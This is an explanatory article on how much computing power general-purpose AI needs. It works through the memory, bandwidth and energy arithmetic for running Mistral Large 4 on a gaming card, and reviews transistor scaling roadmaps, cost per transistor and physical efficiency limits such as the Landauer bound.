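# Will general-purpose AI always need large amounts of computing power? Transistor limits, efficiency, and where AI could run

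## What does it mean to ask how much computing an AI needs?

Computing power, or "compute", is a machine's capacity for arithmetic, and current AI systems use a great deal of it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by multiplying and adding billions of stored numbers. The most capable models run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips. For half a century, engineers made chips faster and cheaper mainly by shrinking the transistors, the tiny switches in them, but this is getting harder as transistors approach the size of atoms. General-purpose AI means a system that can do most of the cognitive work a person can do, including learning unfamiliar tasks. People have long disputed whether such a system will always need a data centre or could one day run on a laptop.

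Estimates differ widely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in January 2023, which Byrnes quotes and rejects, was much higher, at 3e17 (3 followed by 17 zeros) arithmetic operations per second.

Some people doubt that hardware will ever get there. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues from "the physical reality of computation", and his title gives the conclusion. A milder version of the worry is that if chips have nearly stopped improving, whatever needs a data centre today will go on needing one. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents a reply from Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software: present chips stand idle much of the time, and better use of them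 could bring another tenfold gain. (Together AI sells AI computing, so it has an interest in the answer.)

### Which computing, and for which AI?

Some of this distance is real disagreement. Some of it comes from people answering different questions.

How much computing an AI needs depends on whether you mean training it or running it. Training sets a model's parameters (also called weights), the stored numbers that make it up, by repeatedly adjusting them against a mass of examples. Running the finished model is called inference. The two require vastly different amounts of computing. The French company Mistral released a preview of its model Large 4 in October 2026. Training it took 3,800 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI arithmetic) roughly two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. One GPU would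 have needed about 630 years. Running the model takes four GPUs, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

The gap may not have to be so wide. A human brain learns over a few decades, using the same tissue it thinks with. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times smaller when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and he says he has no great explanation for this. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough for training too, given a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. Training and running are also harder to separate for general-purpose AI as defined above, because a system that learns unfamiliar tasks on the job may have to do some of its training while it runs.

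People also confuse the computing needed for a fixed level of ability with the computing needed for the best system available. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running models at home, asks how much hardware a given capability still needs, rather than the more usual question of how much capability a bigger model would add. The computing needed for last year's ability can fall while the computing used for this year's best model rises. Osman expects the best models to stay ahead of those that people run at home. Which quantity matters depends on the concern. A company trying to beat its rivals cares about relative ability, but Byrnes argues that an AI's capacity to engineer a pandemic depends on its absolute ability, even if larger systems exist elsewhere.

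Even "human-level" can mean different levels of ability. Byrnes has in mind a system that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thinks the Metaculus question sets a much lower bar, which a very large language model might clear by brute force. He offers this as a possible reason why forecasters gave a larger estimate for an easier test, since they may have pictured a different kind of machine passing it.

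The total computing power needed also depends on how many copies of the AI run at once. A company with millions of customers needs a data centre even if each customer's conversation could run on a laptop. A large data centre is therefore weak evidence that a single copy of the system needs a lot of computing power.

How much computing an AI needs also depends on how long engineers have had to improve it. The first general-purpose system may be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest cluster of chips in existence, while a version refined for years may need a small fraction of that. Byrnes's estimate assumes a few years of refinement, and the Metaculus question fixes the date at five years after the first demonstration. (Byrnes also disputes that the first system must be huge, since far more people tinker on small clusters than on giant ones.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk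 whom Byrnes quotes, would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995, though he thought that getting close might take a hundred years or a thousand. His claim is about the least computing that could ever be enough, so it is almost no help in predicting what people will run in 2035.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. It measures an amount of computation, such as the total used to train a model. The similar-looking FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, such as the speed of a chip, just as litres measure an amount of water and litres per second measure its flow.

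A chip's rate also depends on how precise the numbers are. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, at 1.05e14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers on its general-purpose circuits. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", or 3.35e15 operations a second. An NVIDIA white paper shows that, for the sister cards, such figures refer to 4-bit numbers on dedicated AI circuits and include a doubling that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. The Metaculus median equals nearly 3,000 of these cards by the lower figure and about 90 by the advertised one, so an estimate in FLOP/s that leaves out the precision can mislead by a factor of thirty.

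Language models read and write text in tokens, units that average a little less than a word. Many models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Others use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The total number of parameters in such a model determines how much storage it takes, while the smaller number active for each token determines how much arithmetic that token takes. Osman compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family, one with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, and a dense one with 27 billion. The dense model takes about a fifteenth of the storage but does more arithmetic for each token.

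Memory capacity is how many bytes a device can hold where its processor can reach them quickly. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can fetch from that memory. Bandwidth matters because a processor can store very little data on its own chip. According to TechPowerUp, the RTX 5090's largest on-chip memory holds 96 megabytes, while a large model's active parameters take up tens of gigabytes, so the card must fetch them again for every new token. When a model writes for one person at a time, fetching the parameters often takes longer than the arithmetic.

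Quantisation eases both problems by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and 4-bit storage cuts that to half a byte. The stored values are less precise, however. NVIDIA's 4-bit format can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and each block of parameters shares a scale factor that adjusts them to the block's range. Some layers lose too much accuracy at 4 bits, so engineers leave them at 8 or 16 bits. When NVIDIA quantised its own 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, the file shrank from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, compared with 275 GB for a pure 4-bit file. NVIDIA reports almost no loss of accuracy on its own tests.

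Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, of the chip company Intel, that transistor counts double about every two years. People use the name for two different trends, the number of transistors on a given area of chip and the number for a given price. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* uses the second. The two trends diverge when newer manufacturing costs more. If density doubles and the price of each square millimetre also doubles, a chip with the same number of transistors gets smaller but no cheaper. According to the article, the law has either already stalled or will soon meet physical limits, depending on the measure.

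NVIDIA's gaming cards illustrate the density version of the question. Dividing the transistor counts in the NVIDIA white paper by the chip areas gives about 45 million transistors per square millimetre for the RTX 3090 of 2020, 125 million for the RTX 4090 of 2022, and 123 million for the RTX 5090 of 2025. Density nearly tripled between the first two cards, then barely changed. NVIDIA used the same manufacturing process for the last two, so the plateau reflects the company's choice more than a physical limit.

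### Mistral Large 4 on a gaming card

Large 4 is a convenient example because Mistral has published its weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run. It serves only to illustrate the arithmetic, since it isn't a general-purpose AI in the sense above. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active, slightly more than the 49 billion active in some early reports. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model uses four of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that always takes part.

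Start with the arithmetic. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter:

2 × 52 billion ≈ 1.04e11 FLOP per token.

This leaves out the extra computation needed to refer back to earlier parts of a long text, which can become large. At 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read, the computation comes to about 5.2e12 FLOP/s.

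Storage depends on the total number of parameters, and 1.05 trillion parameters at half a byte each take up 525 GB. The amount of data fetched per token depends on the number of active parameters, and 52 billion at half a byte each take up 26 GB. Generating 50 tokens a second therefore requires 1.3 terabytes (TB) a second of memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 compares as follows.

| | Large 4 at 4 bits, 50 tokens a second | RTX 5090 |
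|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.2e12 FLOP/s | 1.05e14 FLOP/s |
| Memory for the weights | 525 GB | 32 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.3 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s |

The card has twenty times the arithmetic capacity the model needs but only a sixteenth of the memory. Its bandwidth would be just enough if the weights fit on it.

The actual 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB according to Lautier, presumably because Mistral, like NVIDIA, left some layers at higher precision. These layers are often ones that every token passes through, so the card probably has to fetch more than 26 GB per token. At 36 GB per token, it could no longer reach 50 tokens a second.

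A PC with 525 GB of ordinary memory could keep the weights there and send the card only the experts it needs, but few home computers have that much. The next token may also need different experts. The link between a current gaming card and the rest of the machine carries about 64 GB a second, so if all 26 GB had to cross it for each token, the model would produce two or three tokens a second.

Besides its weights, a model working through a long text must keep in memory intermediate results for every token so far, which engineers call the KV cache. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a user describes fitting a much smaller Mistral model onto a desktop machine with 128 GB. The weights left about 23 GB free, but the cache for a text of 65,536 tokens needed about 36 GB, so the user had to limit texts to 40,000 tokens. The cache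 was this large partly because the user had switched off the model's more compact way of storing these results, so another set-up might have fit a longer text.

Data-centre hardware has a different balance of memory and arithmetic. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 GB, fetches 8 TB a second and performs 1.5e16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Three of them could hold the 610 GB file, and the four that Mistral recommends leave room for long texts. One conversation at 50 tokens a second would use about a three-thousandth of a single chip's arithmetic. Operators therefore run many conversations at once, so that one fetch of the weights can serve many of them. This is a large part of why a data centre can sell tokens cheaply, and a person running one copy at home doesn't get the same saving.

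The time and computing a task takes also depend on how many tokens the model writes. Tom's Hardware reports that the Large 4 preview wrote 200 million output tokens to complete a set of tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, against a median of 81 million for other models. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of the model would take 46 days to write 200 million tokens. Two models with the same number of active parameters can differ severalfold in the computing they use for the same job because one writes more tokens.

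### When a system fits on a device

The example suggests that, in general, a system can run on a device if the device has enough arithmetic capacity, memory, bandwidth and power for it. A shortage of any one is enough to stop it from running, and spare capacity in another seldom makes up for the shortage.

Power has not limited the gaming card so far because it plugs into a wall, but a phone can sustain only a few watts. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, which at full speed works out at about 1.8e11 FLOP per joule (FLOP/J, the usual measure of a chip's efficiency). At that efficiency, the arithmetic for running Large 4 at 50 tokens a second would take about 29 watts, not counting the energy for fetching the weights. Even with 600 GB of fast memory, a phone could not run Large 4 at that speed unless its chip was much more efficient than the card.

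Either side of the condition can change. On the system's side, people can compress a given model further or build a smaller one that does as well. Lautier mentions a "1-bit" version of Large 4 that takes up 233 GB (about 1.8 bits per parameter on average, despite the name), although nobody has published a measurement of how much the compression reduces its ability. In the tests that Tom's Hardware reports, the smaller Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 against 38 for the Large 4 preview, with about a third as many parameters, both total and active. So one model's requirements are only an upper bound on what its level of ability requires. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3-Flash would still fill 160 GB, five times what the gaming card holds.

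Devices' computing speed and memory have improved unevenly. According to the white paper, the AI circuits in NVIDIA's RTX 3080 graphics card could do 119 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which rose to 195 trillion in the 4080 and 225 trillion in the 5080. Memory rose from 10 GB in the 3080 to 16 GB in the 4080, and stayed at 16 GB in the 5080.

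## How close are transistors to the size of atoms?

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Current enters at one end, the source, crosses a short piece of silicon called the channel, and leaves at the other end, the drain. The gate, a metal electrode with a very thin insulator beneath it, sits over the channel. A voltage on the gate draws mobile charges into the channel, which then conducts. Without that voltage, the channel blocks nearly all the current. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), an efficient transistor passes as much current as possible when on, leaks as little as possible when off, and switches quickly between the two.

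Chips use two kinds of transistor. A higher gate voltage turns an n-type transistor on and a p-type transistor off. CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors today, pairs them so that one is always off, which means a circuit draws little power while its state isn't changing.

### The dimensions behind "2 nm"

The most advanced chips in mass production belong to the "2 nm" generation, or process node. The name is a trade name, not a measurement of anything on the chip. A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre, and the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nm, so a part that was actually 2 nm long would span fewer than four repeats.

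Engineers describe a chip's layout by its pitches. The gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates, and the metal pitch is the same distance for the finest wires. Always Be Curious gives both for the 2 nm generation as defined by imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers.

Manufacturers seldom publish the gate length, the distance that current travels under the gate. It must be much shorter than the gate pitch, because each pitch also has to fit a metal contact and two insulating spacers, as SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains. A 2017 white paper from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the chip industry's shared forecast, projected that gates would stop shrinking at about 12 nm, as quoted in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*.

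| | Size | Silicon lattice spacings |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 48 nm | 88 |
| Metal pitch | 22 nm | 41 |
| Gate length (projected minimum) | 12 nm | 22 |
| Thickness of the channel | about 5 nm | 9 |
| What the name would suggest | 2 nm | 4 |

The parts closest to atomic size are thin layers, such as the channel and the insulator under the gate. A small thickness is easier to make than an equally small width or length, because manufacturers can grow a layer almost atom by atom but have to print its outline with light.

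The names once referred to a physical measurement. From 1992, according to EDACafe (2020), the industry's roadmap defined a generation by its half pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring wires. By that rule, today's "2 nm" chips would be called 11 nm chips. The names no longer track the gate pitch either. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, cut its gate pitch from 51 nm in its 5 nm process to 45 nm in its first 3 nm process, according to James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. But WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* gives 48 nm for N3E, the 3 nm version intended for most customers, and imec's figure for the 2 nm generation is also 48 nm. On these figures, gate pitch shrank by about 6% between the 5 nm and 2 nm generations, while the number in the name fell by 60%.

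The last generation on imec's roadmap, due around 2041, is called A2, for two ångströms (0.2 nm). That is less than half a lattice spacing, so no transistor could have a gate of that length.

### What goes wrong as the parts shrink

The gate alone determines whether current flows through a long channel, but in a short one, the drain's electric field reaches far enough in to pull current through even when the gate is off. Manufacturers limit this leakage by making the channel thinner, so that no part of it is far from the gate, and by putting the gate on more sides of it. A 2024 analysis on SemiWiki, which uses data from the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, puts the shortest practical gate at about 30 nm for the old flat transistor, whose gate lies only on top. In the 2010s, manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, a design called the FinFET. The 2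 nm generation uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet.

Thinning the silicon also has a limit. Lammers describes an Intel research transistor with a gate 6 nm long. Intel could thin its silicon sheets to 3 nm without slowing the electrons, but in thinner sheets the electrons scattered off the surfaces and carried less current.

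Tunnelling is another source of leakage. Quantum mechanics gives an electron a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over, and the chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. For a simple barrier of height φ and thickness d, it is roughly

exp(−2d√(2mφ) / ħ),

where m is the electron's effective mass in the material and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. As an illustration, take a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass one fifth that of a free electron. Each nanometre removed then raises the chance about twelvefold, and shortening the gate from 12 nm to 5 nm raises it some forty million times. Tunnelling through the insulator under the gate became serious earlier, when that layer was little more than 1 nm thick. Manufacturers switched from silicon dioxide to hafnium-based insulators, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's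 control.

Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that random heat would start switching transistors at gate lengths of 4 to 5 nm, and says the industry will probably reach that limit by 2030. Reaching it by then now looks unlikely, because other problems are stopping gates from shrinking while they are still well above 5 nm.

Variation between transistors also gets worse. If a 5 nm sheet is one lattice spacing too thick or too thin, its thickness is off by 11%. Printing adds more randomness because light arrives as separate photons, and a tiny feature receives so few that two holes designed to be identical can come out at different sizes, or one can fail to open. More light reduces this variation but slows production. IEEE's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), a chapter of the IRDS, projects that the required dose of light will triple over four generations.

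Shrinking a chip's wires also raises their resistance. Halving both the width and the height quadruples the resistance of each millimetre. In copper wires the increase is even larger, because each wire needs a lining to keep the copper out of the surrounding insulator, and the lining doesn't get thinner in proportion. In a wire 11 nm wide, a 2 nm lining on each side would leave 7 nm for the copper. Electrons in such a narrow wire also collide more often with its surfaces. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), the IRDS chapter on logic and memory chips, describes the resulting growth in resistance as exponential. Better materials can partly offset it. In its 2 nm process, TSMC uses tungsten without a lining for some connections, which cuts the resistance of the gate contact by 55%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting-edge 2nm process node*.

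The memory on a processor, called SRAM, has shrunk even less than the logic. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres at both 5 nm and 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.0175 for the 2 nm process, a reduction of 17% over two generations. The cell in Intel's competing process, 18A, still takes up 0.021, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*.

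This is a serious limit for AI, because a processor that could hold a whole model in its own memory would not have to fetch weights from slower memory elsewhere. TSMC's 2 nm process fits 38 megabits of SRAM on a square millimetre. At that density, the 525 GB of weights in Mistral Large 4 would need 0.11 square metres of SRAM, or about one and a half of the 300 mm wafers on which manufacturers make chips.

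### Why clock speeds stalled

Smaller transistors used to be faster as well. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM calculated that if engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k, the power per unit of area stays the same. The energy of one switching operation is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. The capacitance falls by a factor of k and the voltage squared by k², so the energy falls by k³. The transistor can also switch k times as often, and k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, which together offset the fall in energy.

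| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × k² | × k² |
| Energy per switch | ÷ k³ | ÷ k |
| Clock speed | × k | × k |
| Power per area | unchanged | × k² |

A typical generation had a k of about 1.4, so with the voltage fixed, each generation would double the heat per square millimetre.

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it's off. At room temperature, the gate voltage of an ordinary transistor must change by at least 60 millivolts to change this current tenfold. Lowering the voltage at which the transistor turns on by 0.3 volts increases leakage by a factor of 100,000. By about 2005 designers could not lower this turn-on voltage any further, so they held clock speeds down to keep chips from overheating. HPCwire quotes Tom Conte, a past president of the IEEE Computer Society, saying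 that since then "we’ve been getting more transistors but they’re really not all that much better".

Clock speeds have risen far more slowly since 2004 than in the decades before. The fastest desktop processors have gone from just under 4 GHz to about 6 GHz, so Asterisk slightly overstates the slowdown when it describes speeds as flat. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to build more processing units that work side by side. The slowdown has affected AI less than most software, because the multiplications in a language model are largely independent and can run at the same time.

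The 2020 IRDS forecast no recovery in clock speeds. It projected 3.1 GHz in 2020, 3.5 GHz in 2025 and 2.9 GHz in 2034, because thinner wires would cancel out the gains from better transistors.

### Where the roadmaps stop

The 2017 white paper projected that the pitches would stop shrinking around 2024, because there would be no room left for the contacts between the gates. A narrower contact has a higher resistance, and a thinner spacer lets the gate and the contact interfere with each other. The 2020 edition moved the date to about 2028, after which stacked chips would take over. The 2023 chapter on lithography still projected a long-term switch from shrinking transistors to stacking them. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists a 2025 Update as the newest edition.

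imec's 2026 roadmap gives dimensions for each generation. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that all have the same height. Multiplying the gate pitch by the cell height gives a rough measure of the area that a piece of logic takes up. The first four columns below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the density follows from them.

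| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The gate pitch is projected to stop shrinking around 2030 at 42 nm, about 77 lattice spacings, and most of the gain in density is expected to come from shorter cells. Density would grow 3.2 times by 2038, doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would increase it 64 times. SemiWiki's 2024 analysis uses a different method and projects a similar pace, with logic density rising from under 300 million transistors per square millimetre to about 757 million by 2034.

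imec develops these technologies itself, so its dates are partly goals, and they have slipped. In an earlier edition, reported in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10nm silicon won't arrive until 2039*, A7 was due in 2031.

The manufacturers' plans don't extend that far. TSMC expects to start volume production of its A14 process in late 2028, and Intel's 14A is on a similar schedule. According to SemiWiki, TSMC claims that its 2 nm process is 15% denser than its 3 nm process and offers either 15% more speed or 30% less power. Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of at least 160 nm, which makes its logic about a fifth less dense than imec's figures for the same generation imply. Samsung was the first to mass-produce gate-all-around transistors, which it calls MBCFETs. But its "2 nm" isn't directly comparable with the others, because the three companies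 share no standard for pitches or cell heights, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out.

### Finer printing and thinner channels

Manufacturers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The smallest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

0.32 × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The usual machines have an NA of 0.33 and reach 13 nm. The newer "high-NA" machines, with 0.55, reach 8 nm. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process, while TSMC intends to make A14 without them.

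Manufacturers can already print features smaller than a single exposure allows by printing a layer in two or more steps, although the extra steps cost money. Asterisk is therefore too pessimistic in putting the smallest printable features at tens of nanometres and treating the wavelength of light as an independent reason why shrinking would end within a decade. High-NA machines have drawbacks too. Each exposure covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual area, which is too small for the RTX 5090's chip. The image is also sharp over such a shallow depth that the light-sensitive coating has to be thinner, which makes the random errors worse. An NA of 0.75 would bring the single-exposure limit to just under 6 nm, but the 2023 IRDS chapter warns that such a machine could be less effective than multiple exposures on existing ones.

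To shorten the gate much below 12 nm, manufacturers would probably need a thinner channel than silicon allows. Two-dimensional materials, such as molybdenum disulfide, form sheets less than 1 nm thick. Their surfaces have no broken chemical bonds, so they scatter electrons less than equally thin silicon would. SemiWiki estimates that these materials would allow gates of about 5 nm and a gate pitch of about 30 nm. A team at Tsinghua University claims to have made a laboratory transistor with a 0.34 nm gate from graphene and molybdenum disulfide. Intel (2023) announced the first p-type transistor made with a two-dimensional material on a full-size 300 mm wafer. Mass production would require billions of nearly identical transistors on each chip, and imec doesn't expect that before about 2041.

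### Building upwards

The lower cells in imec's table depend on the complementary FET, or CFET, a new design that stacks the n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS pair on top of each other, in either order. In Intel's experiments, this shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to Always Be Curious. I-Connect007 reports that Intel showed such stacks at a gate pitch of 60 nm in 2023. The following year, TSMC demonstrated a complete working CFET circuit at 48 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest, though it was a single inverter, the simplest logic circuit. SemiWiki expected CFETs in production around 2029, while imec now says 2033.

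Chipmakers are also moving the power wires to the back of the chip. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front and shortens the power's path, which can run through 15 or more layers of metal in current chips.

A more ambitious approach is to stack whole layers of circuits. Asterisk notes that density could in principle grow with the number of layers, without shrinking transistors further, and gives flash memory as a precedent. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* describes flash products with over 300 layers. But flash is for storage, and most of its cells are idle at any moment. In a processor, a large share of the transistors switch billions of times a second, and all of them give off heat.

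Suppose that a stack has n layers, each giving off heat p per unit of area, and that all the heat leaves through the top. Each layer adds a thermal resistance r. The top layer has to pass on the heat of all n layers, the next one down that of n − 1, and so on. The bottom layer is therefore hotter than the cooler by

p·r·(1 + 2 + … + n) = p·r·n(n + 1)/2.

With ten layers, the temperature difference is 55 times as large as with one. This excludes the cooler, which also has to remove ten times as much heat from the same area. The RTX 5090, whose main chip is about 7.5 square centimetres, already draws 575 watts, although some of that goes to its separate memory chips.

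Engineers can manage the heat in stacked layers of transistors by running the layers more slowly, leaving parts of them switched off, or bringing cooling closer to the transistors. The 2020 IRDS calculated that if power per unit of area is not allowed to rise, stacking would force the average clock speed down to 0.8 GHz by 2034. Stacking could still be worthwhile for AI, because four times as many units running at a quarter of the speed can do the same work in parallel. The gain would depend on how much energy each operation uses.

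Layers of memory are easier to add than layers of logic because they give off less heat, though they also tolerate less heat. imec wants to put fast memory into the silicon base that connects a processor to neighbouring chips, and to raise the memory's density from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by 2041. At that density, the 4-bit weights of Mistral Large 4 would fit on 140 square centimetres, which is far too large for a phone but about an eighth of the area they would need in TSMC's present SRAM.

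### Cost per transistor

Higher density used to make transistors cheaper almost automatically. Each generation shrank their dimensions by 30%, which doubled the number that fit in a given area, and the cost of each transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. A process that raises density by only 15%, such as TSMC's 2 nm, lowers the cost per transistor only if the cost of a wafer rises by less than 15%.

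Asterisk's article, citing the consultancy International Business Strategies, says that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm generation, and has since risen to $2.16 at 3 nm. The $2.16 can't be the price of one transistor, because the 92 billion transistors in an RTX 5090 would then cost about $200 billion. The article gives no other unit, but if the figure is per billion transistors, the chip would cost about $200 to make, which is at least plausible.

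TechInsights' estimates are less bleak. In the 2024 SemiWiki analysis, which uses the firm's cost model, the cost of a logic transistor rises at 2 nm, where the shrink is small, and again with the first CFETs, but still falls modestly over the whole period to 2034. The cost of on-chip memory rises, except for one drop when CFETs arrive. Splitting a large chip into several small ones, each made with the cheapest suitable process, could halve the total cost, but only once.

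A more recent assessment from the same firm is more pessimistic. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) writes that the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than transistor density, although he has championed Moore's law for over forty years. Manufacturers keep their costs secret, so all of these figures are consultants' estimates, and they disagree about whether the cost per transistor has been rising or falling slightly. None of them shows a decline close to the old rate of 20 to 30% a year, which made transistors roughly ten to thirty-five times cheaper over a decade. A phone maker that wants twice as many transistors in a phone now has to pay nearly twice as much for them.

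### Earlier predictions of the end

People have announced the end of Moore's law many times, yet the number of transistors on a chip has kept growing. This is a good reason to distrust predictions that a single obstacle will end it by a particular date. The roadmap has often described ways round an obstacle long in advance. According to EDACafe, it had already described the FinFET and new gate insulators in 1998, and manufacturers adopted them over the following decade or so. CFETs and two-dimensional channels may now be at a similar stage.

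The record is less reassuring when we look at which predictions failed. Moore's law itself has changed. In 1965 Gordon Moore expected a doubling every year, but by 1975 he expected one every two years, as Samavedam recalls in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*. People who said that clock speeds would stop rising were right, and those who said that transistors would stop getting much cheaper were at least close. The 2017 white paper's forecast that pitches would stop shrinking around 2024 was also better than its reputation might suggest. TSMC's main 3 nm process had a gate pitch of 48 nm, and the 2 nm generation has about the same. The forecast's mistake was the assumption that the pitch would reach 24 nm first.

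The past record suggests that transistor density will keep growing at about the pace on imec's roadmap, with some risk of delay, but it doesn't support a forecast of a return to doubling every two years. If imec's figures hold, a phone chip of today's size will have about three times as many logic transistors in 2038, and any larger gain will have to come from something other than density.

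## How much more efficient can chips become?

Chips can also improve by using less energy for each operation. Doubling the FLOP per joule doubles the computing possible on a phone that sustains only a few watts, or in a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity. Physics sets a minimum energy for some operations, and today's chips use far more than that.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. To see why, picture a memory that consists of a box with a single gas molecule in it. The molecule stands for 0 when it's in the left half and for 1 when it's in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. A piston can do this by slowly pushing in from the right until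 the volume V has halved. One molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so the work done is

∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all this work has gone into the surroundings as heat. A better memory would still release at least this much heat, because erasing a bit halves the number of states the memory could be in. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At room temperature (300 K), the limit is about 2.9e-21 joules. Experimenters confirmed it in 2012, according to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*.

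A reliable switch has to use more energy than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. The chance that random heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors and each has a billion chances a second to go wrong. Limiting the chip to about one error a year requires a barrier of 63 kT, which is about 90 times the Landauer limit.

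Faster switching takes more energy too. A higher voltage drives more current, which flips the next transistor sooner, but the energy of each switch grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary CMOS circuits also charge and discharge abruptly, which turns nearly all the stored energy into heat each time.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, achieves about 1.4e12 FLOP/J on 16-bit numbers, or 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. That is enough energy to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. A 2020 forum post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, put chips only three orders of magnitude from the limit, because it counted only the energy to switch one transistor. A FLOP takes many switches, and each switch also charges a wire.

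### A model of the CMOS limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate how far the present technology could go. They write the energy of one FLOP as the sum of two parts, one for the transistors and one for the wires:

E = Q × N_T + C × L × N_W × V².

The first part is the energy of one transistor switching, Q, times the number of transistors that switch. In the second part, C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length, N_W is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Each variable has an optimistic and a pessimistic value for 4-bit arithmetic.

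| | Range | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | 33 |
| Switches per FLOP, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 100 |
| Capacitance, C | 2e-11 to 2e-10 farads per metre | 10 |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 15 |
| Wires per FLOP, N_W | 30 to 3,000 | 100 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 6 (36 when squared) |

The lowest energy per switch is about ten times the Landauer limit. The estimate for the number of switches per operation starts with a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so the lower figure is about 30 switches. The upper figure, about 3,000, assumes that controlling the calculation takes ten times as many transistors and that all of them switch. Each switch needs at least one wire, so the number of wires has the same range.

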